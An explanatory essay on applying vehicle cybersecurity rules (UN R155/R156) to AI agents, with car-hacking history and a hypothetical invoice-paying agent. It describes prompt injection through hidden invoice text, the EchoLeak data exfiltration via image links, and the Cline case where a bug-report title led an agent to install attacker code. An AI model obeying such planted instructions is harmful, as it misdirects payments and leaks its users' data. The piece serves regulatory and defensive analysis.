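# Applying vehicle cybersecurity rules to deployed AI agents

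## Why vehicles need security approval and what hijacking an AI agent means

Vehicle cybersecurity regulation requires car makers to convince a public authority, before they sell a car, that they have protected it against attack through its electronics. The two main instruments are UN Regulation No. 155 (R155), on cyber security, and UN Regulation No. 156 (R156), on software updates. An AI agent is software in which a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, a browser or a payment system. Strangers can send data to both agents and connected cars from a distance, and a successful attacker gains control over actions as well as access to information. These similarities are the reason to ask how far the vehicle rules would apply to agents.

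### The Jeep attack of 2015

Small computers called electronic control units operate the brakes, engine and steering of a modern car, and they exchange short messages over shared wiring known as the CAN bus. In 2010 researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego showed that anyone who could send messages over that wiring could stop the engine or interfere with the brakes. Critics replied that someone with physical access to the car could just as well cut a cable. A year later the same groups broke into a car remotely, but they did not name it. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) recounts this history to explain its choice of target. Valasek and Miller had already controlled a Ford and a Toyota from inside the car, and the industry had again answered that physical access made it easy, so they wanted a car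 they could reach from anywhere. They chose the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, whose radio was connected to both of the car's internal networks.

The radio had its own connection to the Sprint mobile network, and a service inside it that could run commands accepted connections from anyone on that network. The attackers found a car's network address and used the service to run their code. This gave them control of the radio and climate system and access to the car's location, but not control of the brakes, because the radio's main chip could reach the CAN bus only through a second chip, which would send little beyond a fixed list of messages. They then used the main chip to replace the second chip's software with an altered version, which worked because there was no signature check. After that they could send any messages they liked, including ones that turned the steering wheel, killed the engine and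 disabled the brakes. Most of this worked only at low speed, because it relied on diagnostic messages meant for mechanics, which most control units ignore once the car is moving faster than 5 to 10 miles an hour.

On a test drive for *Wired*, the pair cut the Jeep's transmission and later its brakes, and it ended up in a ditch (Scientific American, *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*).

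Fiat Chrysler, the maker, had known about the exposed service since October 2014 and had known since May 2015 that it could be reached over the mobile network. It released a patch on 16 July 2015, five days before the *Wired* article, and then recalled 1,416,903 vehicles, according to its filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461*, 2017). Sprint closed the port on its network on 22 July, according to Fiat Chrysler (Valasek and Miller give 24 July), which ended the long-range risk for every car at once. The patch reached cars much more slowly because the company sent owners a USB stick by post. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that about 80% of the vehicles had been repaired by July 2016 and nearly 99% by July 2017.

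When NHTSA opened its inquiry into the recall remedy, its *ODI Resume* (2015) listed no crashes, injuries or complaints, only the researchers' demonstration. Fiat Chrysler did not concede that the flaw was legally a defect, and its filing described the exploit as needing physical access to a vehicle. The researchers did need that access during their months of preparation, but the attack itself required no contact with the victim's car.

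### From recall to approval before sale

A recall deals with cars already on the road, while type approval is permission that an authority gives before sale. The authority examines samples of a design, and if they meet the requirements, the maker may sell every vehicle built to that design without a separate inspection of each. Under a 1958 UN agreement, countries that apply a given UN vehicle regulation must accept one another's approvals under it. According to the UK Department for Transport's *GB type approval scheme*, 75% to 80% of passenger car requirements are set at this international level. The system covered brakes and lamps long before hacking was a concern.

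No single attack produced the security rules. The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, set up a task force on cyber security and over-the-air updates in November 2016, with members from governments, industry and trade bodies. The Jeep attack and earlier research had answered the objection that such attacks needed someone inside the car. But Guichard (2017), a UN official, used WannaCry rather than the Jeep as his example when he made the case for the task force the following summer. In *Security Aspects of Intelligent Vehicle System*, he asked the audience to imagine that this ransomware, which had spread around the world that May, had hit transport. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) gave unauthorised remote access and illegal over-the-air software changes as its reasons for making UN cyber security rules mandatory as soon as possible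 after they took effect.

WP.29 adopted R155 and R156 on 24 June 2020, as the law blog Inside Global Tech reported, and both entered into force in January 2021. The vote on R155 was 42 to 0, with one abstention, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2020). A UN press release, published in Forensic Magazine as *UN Regulations on Cybersecurity Pave Way for Connected Vehicles*, called the two regulations the first internationally harmonised and binding norms in the field. According to the release, the EU, Japan and South Korea were expected to adopt them first, and together built just over a third of the world's vehicles.

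The Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), or R155, sets two layers of requirements, one for the manufacturer's organisation and one for each vehicle type. The manufacturer must obtain a certificate for its cyber security management system (CSMS), the processes it uses to handle security risk from a vehicle type's development until the last vehicle of that type leaves the road. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it sooner. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must also show its risk assessment, protections and test results. The approval authority, or a testing firm acting for it, then tests a vehicle of that type, focusing on the risks rated high. A manufacturer needs a valid certificate to get a type approved, and may lose existing approvals if the certificate expires or the authority withdraws it.

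Approval authorities audit the manufacturer's organisation because a test at the time of sale is weak evidence that a car will still be secure in its tenth year on the road. A headlamp design that passes its test today will pass the same test next year, but a radio that resists every known attack today may fail next month, when somebody finds a new one. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, likewise contrasts R155 and R156, which rest on audits and interviews, with conventional vehicle regulations. Under R156, the audit covers the manufacturer's processes for preparing and delivering updates.

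The same guidance lists the EU dates. The Department for Transport set the dates for Great Britain in September 2025, after manufacturers objected that the dates it first proposed were too early. The dates for cars and goods vehicles in ordinary series production are as follows.

| Market and rule | New vehicle types | All new complete vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| EU, R155 | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
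| EU, R156 | 6 July 2022 if the maker's updates affect approved characteristics after registration; otherwise 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 if the maker's updates affect approved characteristics after registration |
| Great Britain, R155 and R156 | 1 June 2026 | 1 June 2027 |

Vehicles that several firms build in stages, such as a van chassis with another company's body, have later dates in Great Britain and, under R156, in the EU.

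### What an agent consists of

A hypothetical company uses an "invoice agent" that reads about 2,000 messages from outsiders every month. The agent also searches the web, writes to the accounting system, and pays invoices of up to €5,000 without human approval.

The agent is built around a learned model, which takes in text and produces text. Its instructions are a standing text that sets out the model's job, for example to pay an invoice only if it matches an order. Its tools are the mailbox, the browser, the accounting system and the payment system. Its memory keeps notes on suppliers from one day to the next. Its permissions, including the €5,000 limit, determine what the tools will do on its behalf.

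Ordinary software ties these together. It sends the model one long text containing the instructions, the relevant notes, a description of the tools and the latest email. If the model replies with a request to use a tool (pay €1,840 to this account), the software carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model has finished. The model has no direct connection to the bank. Usually one firm trains the model (the model developer), another writes the software around it (the agent builder), and a third puts the agent to work (the deployer, here the invented company).

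Hijacking an agent means making it pursue an attacker's aims instead of its user's. With the invoice agent, the attacker's obvious aim is money. The €5,000 limit applies only to each payment, so thirty false invoices at the limit would still cost €150,000.

### Three routes to a takeover

One way to hijack an agent is to break into the servers it runs on or steal the passwords and keys it uses. This is ordinary computer crime, and it resembles the first half of the Jeep attack, in which a service accepted connections from strangers that it should have blocked.

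An attacker can also hijack an agent by tampering with its model or components, for example by slipping poisoned examples into the training data, swapping the model file for an altered one, or publishing a useful-looking tool with hidden functions. The closest parallel in cars is the Jeep's reprogrammed second chip. Accessories can also make a car vulnerable. *Connected and Exposed* (Hegyi and Erdődi, 2025), a survey of attacks on connected vehicles and the standards meant to prevent them, describes how researchers controlled the wipers and brakes of a 2013 Corvette by sending text messages to a plug-in device of the kind that insurers hand out.

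In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in text, images or other data that the agent will read during its normal work, and the model follows them. For example, an invoice might include a line in white type saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent should update its records and pay the new account. The attacker doesn't need to break in or tamper with any part of the system. Every component works as built. The mailbox delivers the mail, the model reads it, and the payment system executes a request from an agent that has permission to make it.

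EchoLeak is the best-known case from 2025. The security firm Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. The attacker only had to send an employee an email worded as if for a human reader, which got it past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email appeared to cover, Copilot fetched the email along with confidential material. The hidden instructions made Copilot put some of that material into the web address of an image, and the employee's own software sent the data out when it tried to load the image. The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no affected customers, so EchoLeak remains a demonstration by researchers, though on a widely used product. Copilot in that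 role could leak data but, unlike the invoice agent, could not make payments.

A case from February 2026 involved a real attack. The maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, had set up an agent to sort public bug reports and allowed it to run commands. Anyone could file a report, and the software inserted the report's title into the model's input. The researcher Adnan Khan showed that a suitably worded title could make the agent install an attacker's code, which could then reach the credentials used to publish Cline's releases. Eight days after Khan went public, someone used a stolen credential to publish a version of Cline that quietly installed a different agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. That version stayed available for about eight hours. The case combined the three routes, because injected text opened the way to stolen keys, which the attacker used to put a tampered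 component on other people's machines.

### What the vehicle rules take for granted

Sprint was able to end the long-range threat to the Jeep by closing a port, because strangers had no need to reach that service. The invoice agent can't be cut off from strangers in the same way, because its job is to read what they send.

The two systems also differ in how they separate commands from data. A message on the Jeep's wiring has an identifier, a length and fixed fields. In the message that steers the car during automatic parking, for example, two bytes give the turning force and another holds a checksum. The receiving unit cannot be sure who sent the message, a weakness that Valasek and Miller exploited, but the format distinguishes a steering command from data such as a radio station's name. Engineers can define the boundary between commands and data, and when an attacker crosses it, they can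 look for the specific mistake and fix it. The model in the invoice agent receives its employer's instructions and the supplier's email as one stream of text. Training can make it much more likely to follow the instructions and treat the email only as information, but no rule inside the model guarantees this.

The vehicle rules also depend on the maker being able to write down what its product will do. Under R155, the authority tests whether the maker has implemented the measures it documented, which is sensible for much of a car. When the Jeep's brake unit received contradictory instructions about emergency braking, it switched off the collision-prevention feature as designed, and a tester can confirm that kind of behaviour. But nobody has written down what the invoice agent's model will do with each possible email, and it may pay a false invoice that it would ignore if the wording were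 different.

Cars no longer fully fit the assumptions that a product keeps data separate from commands and that its behaviour is fully specified. Hegyi and Erdődi report a 2020 experiment in which researchers put small stickers on a road sign and a Tesla on Autopilot sped up towards 85 miles an hour in a 35 zone. R155 defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a sign is not obviously such a threat. This is still an edge case for cars, but it is the central problem for agents. The question for each duty in the vehicle regime, from the audit of the organisation to the response after an attack, is therefore what it can still establish about a product that may violate both assumptions.

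## Auditing the organisation

A car maker applies for a cyber security certificate by sending an approval authority a description of its cyber security management system (CSMS) and a signed declaration. R155 prescribes the declaration's wording, in which a named person attests that the required processes "are installed and will be maintained", so the signature covers the coming years as well as the day of the audit. The authority then checks whether the processes exist and whether they work.

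### What the auditors look for

R155, in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists eight things for which the manufacturer must show a process:

- managing cyber security within the organisation
- identifying risks to each vehicle type, including every threat in the regulation's own annex
- assessing, ranking and treating those risks
- verifying that it has dealt with them appropriately
- testing the security of each vehicle type
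- keeping the risk assessment current
- monitoring for attacks and new weaknesses, responding to them, and checking that existing protections still work
- supplying data that helps people analyse an attack afterwards

It must also show how it manages its dependence on suppliers and that it will fix serious weaknesses "within a reasonable timeframe", a phrase R155 does not define.

The system has to cover three phases of a vehicle type's life: development, which ends with type approval; production; and post-production, which lasts until no vehicle of that type is in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked the other countries in May 2026 what legal basis there is for duties that continue after production ends, and what should happen when a manufacturer has closed and can't carry them out.

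R155 largely lets each authority decide how to conduct the audit. Italy's Ministry of Sustainable Infrastructure and Mobility (2022) set out its method in a guide to the regulation. A commission of two or three people spends up to six days reading documents, up to five preparing, and up to five at the manufacturer's premises, where it can see papers too confidential to send. The report, the findings and the certificate take up to five more days, so the whole process takes at most 21 days if the manufacturer passes first time.

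The commission gives each requirement 2, 1 or 0 points and takes the average. A manufacturer fails if it scores zero on any requirement. If there are no zeros, the average is 1 plus the share of requirements with full marks, so the pass mark of 1.7 requires full marks on at least 70% of them. A manufacturer that scores between 1.4 and 1.7 must correct its weaknesses and undergo one further audit, and one that scores lower fails.

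The criteria behind the scores are stricter than this arithmetic may suggest. Under the Italian guide, the management process is inadequate if staff routinely bypass it to meet business goals, or if security depends entirely on users carefully following manual procedures. A manufacturer fails on risk identification if it does this only once. It fails on testing if it takes a vendor's claims at face value, or assumes that its products are secure because it knows of no problems so far. To pass on testing, it must be able to justify its confidence in a way that a third party can verify.

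### How a manufacturer can lose its certificate

While the three-year certificate is valid, Italy's authority carries out a surveillance audit at least every twelve months. R155 allows an authority to check at any time and requires it to withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements. The manufacturer must report any change that affects the certificate's relevance, and the authority then decides whether to check again. Italy's authority promises an answer in about a month.

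When the certificate expires, R155 treats this as a modification of every vehicle approval that relied on it, much as if the manufacturer had changed the cars themselves. This does not cancel the approvals automatically. The authority can accept that a type still complies, ask for further assessment, or withdraw the approval. Managers have a strong reason to keep the processes going after the auditors have left, because losing the certificate puts the manufacturer's whole range in question, whereas a failed test affects only the model tested.

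### Keeping authorities consistent

An approval from one country counts in the others, so a manufacturer can choose where to apply, and without some check the most lenient authority could set the standard for everyone. To prevent this, the regulation requires each authority to upload its assessment methods and criteria, in English, to a shared UN database called DETA at least 14 days before it first grants an approval. The description must be detailed enough for other authorities to see what minimum performance the authority demands for each requirement. The other authorities then have 14 days to comment. If the authority can't accommodate their comments, the matter goes to the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles, GRVA, which agrees a common interpretation that binds them all. An authority that changes its methods must share them again.

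The authority must also upload each approval it grants, with the supporting documents, to the DETA database within 14 days. Other countries may study and dispute the approval. GlobalAutoRegs reports that 23 authorities had uploaded about 153,300 approvals by late 2026. That figure covers all vehicle regulations, and it does not show that anyone closely reads another authority's R155 files.

A separate weakness emerged when one authority issued a manufacturer's certificate and another approved its vehicle. France's *UN R155* (2022) proposed guidance stating that authorities could recognise certificates from other countries, and WP.29 later adopted a version of that text. Germany objected in August 2025 and again in March 2026, when it reported a case in which this split had caused problems with assessment and enforcement, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend UN R155 and UN R156*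 (2026). In such a case, the authority approving the vehicle has not examined the manufacturer's security processes, and if it later finds them inadequate, it cannot withdraw the certificate because another authority issued it.

In May 2026 France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom jointly proposed that an authority must refuse approval unless it issued the certificate itself. They wanted one authority to make the full assessment and to make clear which authority the manufacturer reports to (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155 and R156*, 2026). The proposal also covers the equivalent certificate for software updates.

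Industry opposed requiring the authority that approves a vehicle to certify the manufacturer's management system as well. Large manufacturers use several approval authorities, and a management system covers the whole company, so several authorities would end up certifying the same system. OICA, CLCCR and CLEPA's *Position on GRVA/2026/30* (2026), from trade bodies representing vehicle makers, bodybuilders and parts suppliers, adds that the legal consequences of a challenge to one of those certificates remain unsettled. Other comments, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *CSMS and SUMS*, point out that ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, the general management standards for quality and the environment, have no such rule. As an alternative, OICA and CLEPA's *UN R155* (2026) would still allow separate authorities to certify the system and approve the vehicle, but would let the approving authority demand information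 about the system, refuse approval if it gets too little, and receive the manufacturer's later reports.

GRVA adopted an amended version of the single-authority proposal in September 2026, and WP.29 is due to vote on it in March 2027. The industry alternative would deal with missing information, but the approving authority still could not withdraw the certificate, so the enforcement half of Germany's complaint would remain unresolved.

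For AI agents, the split would be normal because the model developer and the agent builder are often in different countries. An authority assessing the invoice agent would have to either rely on another body's audit of the model developer or send its own auditors there, along with every other authority whose agent builders use the same model. Sharing audits seems hard to avoid, so the approving authority would need some power over a certificate it did not issue.

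### Evidence that the regime works

R155 has changed what manufacturers sell. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024, when the rules reached existing models, but kept selling it elsewhere. It did so even though R155 made allowances for older designs. For types approved before July 2024, a manufacturer that could not have followed a certified process during development could instead show that it had given security adequate consideration, and it could use another protection where a listed one was technically infeasible. Such withdrawals show that the rule constrains manufacturers and that meeting it costs money. They are weaker evidence about security, because a manufacturer may drop an ageing model when redesigning it would cost more than the profit left in it, regardless of how easy the car is to attack.

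Flaws found since then seem at first to point the other way. *Hacking Kia* describes weaknesses that Curry and other security researchers discovered on 11 June 2024. Starting from a licence plate, they could take control of functions on many recent Kias in about 30 seconds. On most of the newer models they could locate, unlock and start the car. They could also add themselves as a second user, invisible to the owner. Dark Reading's *Millions of Kia Vehicles Open to Remote Hacks via License Plate* reports that Kia fixed the problem in mid-August and confirmed that nobody had exploited it maliciously.

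The Subaru case is more instructive because the mistakes were elementary. *Hacking Subaru* describes how Curry and Shubham Shah found a website in November 2024 that Subaru employees used to manage connected cars. Its password reset page let anyone who knew an employee's email address set a new password, with no confirmation. They worked out a valid address from the company's usual format and a few names on LinkedIn. The site then asked for a second proof of identity, but this was only an overlay in the browser, and the site worked normally once they removed it. They then had access to customers' cars across the United States, Canada and Japan, including a year of location history for each. With a friend's permission, they added themselves to her car's account and unlocked the car, and she received no notification.

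Neither of Curry's articles mentions R155 or a certificate. But Subaru and Kia both sell cars in the EU, where R155 has applied to all new cars in ordinary series production since July 2024, so Subaru very probably held a certificate when Curry and Shah broke in. Kia's flaw existed both before and after that deadline, although Kia would have needed a certificate earlier for any new type it launched in the EU.

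It is less clear whether an auditor should have caught such flaws. R155 requires manufacturers to consider threats such as unauthorised internet access to the servers behind connected cars and abuse of privileges by staff. Yet *Navigating the road to automotive cybersecurity compliance* (Oberti, Abrate et al., 2024) describes R155 as primarily about systems on board the vehicle, and assigns the supporting servers to NIS2, a separate EU directive on network security. The Italian guide also says that the audit is not meant to cover a company's entire information security system. An employee website that can unlock cars lies on the boundary between the vehicle's systems and the company's. An agent's model, tools and memory all run on servers, so an audit that excluded servers would leave out most of the product.

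The Subaru case also offers some evidence in the regime's favour. Subaru fixed the flaw about 16 hours after Curry reported it, which is the kind of prompt repair that a process for responding to weaknesses is meant to produce. But its testing and monitoring had apparently missed a password reset that outsiders could abuse within a day of looking. So a certified organisation can respond well and still make a basic error, though we can't tell from one case how often that happens.

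Nobody appears to have published a measurement of R155's effect on security, and the effect would be difficult to measure. The rule reached all manufacturers in a market at roughly the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group, and the number of reported flaws depends on how many researchers are looking. Manufacturers report to authorities at least once a year, including on new attacks, and authorities might be able to compare these reports over time. For now, the case for auditing organisations rests on argument and individual incidents.

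### What an auditor would ask an AI company

The eight processes apply to agents with little rewording, but the audit questions differ for the model developer and the agent builder. The developer can make the model less likely to obey text planted by an attacker, while the builder determines how much damage the model can do if it obeys.

| Process under R155 | Question for the model developer | Question for the agent builder |
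|---|---|---|
| Managing security | Who can stop a release on security grounds, and has anyone ever done so? | Who approves an agent's tools and permissions, and who signs for exceptions? |
| Identifying risks | How do you look for new ways to make the model follow instructions hidden in data? | Which outsiders can put text in front of the agent, and by what routes? |
| Assessing and treating risks | Which kinds of hijacking lead you to retrain the model, and which do you accept? | What is the most a hijacked agent could pay out, delete or disclose? |
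| Verifying treatment | What rate of successful hijacking did you set as your limit before you tested? | Which limits hold even when the model does what the attacker wants? |
| Testing | Who attacks the model, for how long, and do they adapt to its defences? | Do you attack the complete agent with its real tools, or rely on the developer's figures? |
| Keeping the assessment current | Which new attacks or changes to the model trigger a fresh assessment? | What do you check again when the developer replaces the model? |
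| Monitoring and responding | How do you learn that someone has hijacked a customer's agent? | Who can suspend the agent, and how quickly? |
| Supplying data | What records can you give a customer after an attack? | Can you reconstruct everything the agent read before a given payment? |

The Italian criteria for failure could be used here with little change. A builder that relied on the developer's published hijacking figures would be taking a vendor's claims at face value. A deployer who argued that the invoice agent had run for six months without trouble would be assuming security from the absence of known problems. That record proves little if nobody has yet seriously attacked the agent, or if a false invoice looks like a real one in the accounts. An arrangement that relies on the finance team to read every payment carefully would fail under the criterion about manual procedures.

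Some parts of the audit would need to change for AI agents. An auditor can compare the result of a test on a car's brake unit with a specification. Testing a model gives the rate at which attacks succeed, which is informative only if the attackers tried hard enough. Auditors would therefore need to judge the quality of the attacks, which takes different expertise. Italy's requirements for its cyber security auditor would not prepare someone to judge how strong a prompt injection test is. They are an engineering or architecture degree, five years in a testing service and at least 40 hours of training in R155 and the vehicle security standard ISO/SAE 21434.

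The three phases also fit agents imperfectly. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can end the post-production phase by switching the model off. If it has published the model's files for anyone to download, copies may stay in use for years, and the developer may be unable to find or update them. Germany's question about manufacturers that close down is likely to come up sooner with agent builders, many of which are young companies.

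The three-year certificate covers a developer's processes, which can remain the same even though the developer may replace its model several times in that period. An audit of the organisation is therefore more useful for agents than an approval tied to one model version. The duty to report changes matters more than the expiry date. A developer that cut its testing period from eight weeks to one would have changed the basis of the certificate, even if the next model turned out to be better.

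### ISO/IEC 42001 and developers' own commitments

AI already has a management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system" in any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. The organisation must define responsibilities, assess AI risks, consider the effects of its systems on people and society, audit itself and have its management review the results. It must also compare its controls with a reference list and justify any listed controls it leaves out. Private certification bodies audit organisations that want a certificate.

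ISO/IEC 42001 and the CSMS overlap a good deal in how they expect a company to be organised. But ISO/IEC 42001 covers the whole range of AI risks, including unfairness and poor data, so hijacking is one concern among many, and the standard has no equivalent of R155's compulsory list of attacks. The organisation also chooses which activities the certificate covers, so a company could hold a valid certificate for an internal chatbot and sell an agent that no auditor has seen. Losing the certificate doesn't by itself take a product off the market, whereas a car maker without a CSMS certificate cannot get a new vehicle type approved.

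Model developers have also published security commitments, in documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Their security sections deal mainly with preventing the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and call for stronger protection of models with more dangerous capabilities. This protection is worthwhile and an audit could check it, but a developer that guards its weights perfectly could still supply a model that follows emailed instructions to pay false invoices. Developers also write these documents and can revise them, so an auditor would have to check what the developer did the last time a commitment conflicted with a release date.

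### A certificate shows processes, not security

The obvious objection to auditing an organisation is that a company can have excellent procedures and an insecure product, as Subaru's password reset illustrates. Auditors sample documents and interview people for a few days, so a company that does well may be better at preparing for audits than at security. A certificate could even do harm if it led customers to stop checking for themselves.

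For cars, the audit and the vehicle test make up fairly well for each other's limits, provided that the authority carries out both properly. The authority tests a vehicle of each type, but this test can't cover future attacks. An auditor can check whether the manufacturer looks for new attacks and whether it dealt promptly with the last ones.

The reply is weaker for agents, because a product test covers only a sample of the emails that the model might receive, so more depends on the certificate. An audit could provide some of the missing assurance if it required results as well as procedures. Suppose that 20 of the invoice agent's 2,000 monthly messages contain an attack and that 1% of attacks succeed. That gives 0.2 successful attacks a month, or about 2.4 a year, and an annual loss of €12,000 if each produces one payment at the limit. An auditor can't confirm that the 1% rate will hold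 next year, but can ask for the figure and the test behind it, find out who judged the loss acceptable, and refuse the certificate if nobody did.

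## Defining what is approved and who answers for it

Besides its certificate, a manufacturer needs approval for each vehicle type, so it has to say which vehicles belong to the same type. R155, in the Official Journal of the European Union, treats vehicles as one type if they share the manufacturer's designation and do not differ in the essential aspects of their electrical architecture and external interfaces "with respect to cyber security". The architecture is the set of control units and the connections between them, and the external interfaces are the ways in from outside, such as the mobile connection or the diagnostic port. Differences in paint or seats do not create a new type. But a Jeep Cherokee without a mobile connection could belong to a different type from the one that Valasek and Miller attacked, even if the two looked identical.

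An approval must cover a fixed vehicle type because test results from sample vehicles apply to the rest only if they match the samples in the respects that mattered. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the framework law for vehicle approval, the manufacturer certifies that a vehicle it has produced conforms to the approved type. Under R155, the authority may withdraw the approval if sample vehicles fail to comply. Both steps require a written description to compare the vehicle with. The application must therefore describe the systems and components relevant to cyber security, their interactions and the external interfaces, and include a diagram. The authority must keep this file available for at least ten years after production ends.

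### The invoice agent as a type

An equivalent description of the invoice agent would have six elements.

| Element | What the application would record | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One dated version of a general-purpose model, running on the developer's servers | Model developer |
| Instructions | The standing text, including the rule to pay an invoice only if it matches an order | Agent builder, with additions by the deployer |
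| Tools | Mailbox, web browser, accounting system, payment system | Agent builder, and the deployer if the builder allows add-ons |
| Memory | Notes on suppliers, which the agent writes and later rereads | The agent, in the course of its work |
| Permissions | Edit supplier records; pay up to €5,000 per invoice without approval, with no cap on the number of payments | Deployer, within the builder's limits |
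| Connected data | Orders, past invoices and supplier records; about 2,000 outside messages a month; any public web page | Deployer for the company's own data, strangers for the rest |

A car maker controls nearly everything in its description of a car until it sells the car. With a deployed AI agent, three companies share that control, and people outside those companies write part of what the agent reads.

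The application can specify the exact model version and instructions, which stay fixed until someone updates them. The agent's memory and connected data change every day, so the application can only set rules for which sources the agent reads, what it may write down, and how the deployer can inspect and erase its notes. The phone contacts stored in a car's radio can also change after approval, but they don't affect the steering, whereas an agent's notes can affect its actions. For example, if an email leads the agent to record a false note that a supplier has changed banks, the agent could misdirect payments for months. Two agents that match the same description may behave differently because of what each has read.

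### How many versions there are to test

Suppose the builder offers the agent with a choice of 3 models, 10 optional tools and 4 permission levels. Each tool is either present or absent, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of tools and 3 × 1,024 × 4 = 12,288 configurations in all. A testing firm that spent one day on each configuration would need more than 33 years, and adding an eleventh optional tool would double the number of configurations.

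Optional equipment creates the same problem for car makers. R155 reduces it by defining a vehicle type so that options count only if they change the essential architecture or interfaces, and the EU framework allows one type to contain several variants and versions. The agent builder could likewise group its tools by what they connect the agent to. For example, four of the ten might bring in text from outsiders, three might read only the company's own records, and three might send something out or change something. If the tester switches on either every tool in a group or none of them, there are 2^3 = 8 combinations of tools and 3 × 8 × 4 = 96 configurations, 1/128 as many as before. If each permission level also includes everything the level below it allows, the tester might try only the highest, which leaves 24 configurations. The drawback is that an agent would be judged at the riskiest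 permission level even if a cautious deployer had chosen a lower one.

This saving depends on tools in the same group being interchangeable, and on the full group being the worst case. Neither is certain, because the model chooses between tools partly by their names and descriptions, so an extra tool can change how it uses the others. Li and Gao's *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) includes a log in which two suppliers had each provided a tool called "send_email". The model picked one, and according to the study, the programs that run such tools do not verify the model's choice. The two tools have the same interface on paper, but it matters a great deal which one gets the message.

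Grouping the three models as well would be a mistake, even if they have the same architecture, because the word means something different for models than for cars. A car's architecture determines which units can send messages to which, so an attacker can use many of the same routes in two cars with the same wiring. A model's architecture is only the layout of its calculations. How the model responds to a sentence depends on billions of numbers set during training, and a developer can train two models with the same layout on different data, or give only one of them extra practice at ignoring planted instructions.

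If a second model obeyed 5% of attacks instead of the 1% assumed earlier, the same number of attacks would lead to 12 false payments a year rather than 2.4, even though the two agents have the same tools, permissions and diagram. So the type description has to name the exact model version, and each version needs its own test results. Permissions are much safer to group, because ordinary software enforces them regardless of what the model does.

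### The builder as manufacturer

EU law makes the manufacturer responsible for all aspects of the approval, even if it was not directly involved in every stage of design and construction. The Vehicle Certification Agency states that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under R155, so a company that makes only car radios cannot apply. It also states that manufacturers must work out which suppliers could introduce a risk and pass security requirements down to them. UN guidance suggests using contracts for this. The approval authority checks that the manufacturer has collected and verified the necessary information from its supply chain, and must refuse approval if it does not receive enough information to assess the vehicle.

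The invoice agent's builder is the closest equivalent to a manufacturer, since it picks the model, writes the surrounding software and decides which tools to offer. Making one company answer for the whole product helps the deployer, because a firm that has paid thirty false invoices shouldn't have to work out whether the model or the software was at fault before it knows which company to contact.

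An agent's builder may have little power over its most important supplier, the model developer. A car maker can specify how it wants a radio secured, and the Vehicle Certification Agency warns suppliers that these requirements may differ from one manufacturer to another. A small builder usually buys access to a model on the developer's standard terms and has no say in how the model is trained. It probably won't see the developer's unpublished attack results either.

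R155 has a provision that would help with the missing information. A supplier can make confidential details available for the authority's checks, and the authority must keep them confidential. A model developer could submit its hijacking tests this way, and builders could rely on the authority's assessment without seeing the tests. If a developer refused, the authority would have to turn down every builder that used its model. This would be hard on the builders, but the prospect of losing them as customers may be the strongest pressure such a regime could put on a developer.

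A sensible rule would hold each party responsible for what it controls. The developer would answer for supplying the version it tested and for disclosing the weaknesses it knows about. The builder would answer for everything else in the product, including the decision to use that model. A builder that let a model with a 5% failure rate make unlimited payments could not blame the developer.

### Deployers and the gap in R155

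In April 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that R155 requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers but not from operators, who are their customers. The UN's regulation on automated driving systems lets operators run services with automated vehicles and permits remote shutdown of the driving system. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises the argument, a vehicle could receive unauthorised requests from an operator that is under attack. The UK proposed that manufacturers should identify such risks, tell operators about them, and set out the minimum security they expect for workstations that connect to the driving system. This could be done through R155's annex of threats and protections.

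The UK first raised the gap in September 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN task force concluded in June 2026 that the proposal needed further development and did not discuss it that September, although it invited members to consider a general refresh of the annex.

The gap would be wider for agents. A member of the deployer's finance team may be able to raise the €5,000 limit, connect another mailbox or add to the instructions. An attacker who took over that person's account could raise the limit to €50,000 and send a single false bill that matched a false order, without planting instructions in an invoice. The model and the builder's software would both have worked as described, and a rule about suppliers would not cover the deployer, where the break-in happened.

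Advice to deployers on how to protect themselves, like that the UK suggests for operators, is useful but not binding. The builder can go further by building some protection into the product. For example, the software could require two people to approve a higher limit, and refuse any limit above the range the authority has approved. The deployer still controls other matters, such as who has a login and how quickly someone questions an odd payment. A regime for agents would have to place those duties on deployers directly, regardless of what existing law already requires of them.

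### Software that others add

Drivers also change a car by installing apps, and R155 doesn't require the manufacturer to get each app approved. If the vehicle has a dedicated environment for storing and running aftermarket software, the manufacturer must take proportionate measures to secure that environment, and the authority must refuse approval if it has not. The regulation's annex lists corrupted or badly secured apps as a threat. The matching protections are to assess the software's security, authenticate it and guard it against alteration, and to limit the risk from third-party software whose presence on the vehicle is "intended or foreseeable". A manufacturer therefore can't excuse itself by saying that it never recommended an app. The principle is to confine any harm to the app's own function, so a bad music app should have no way to reach the brakes.

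Agents commonly use two kinds of add-on, skills and Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. A skill is a downloadable package of plain-language instructions, often with scripts, that runs on the user's computer with the user's privileges. An MCP server offers tools through MCP, a shared interface that Anthropic introduced in late 2024.

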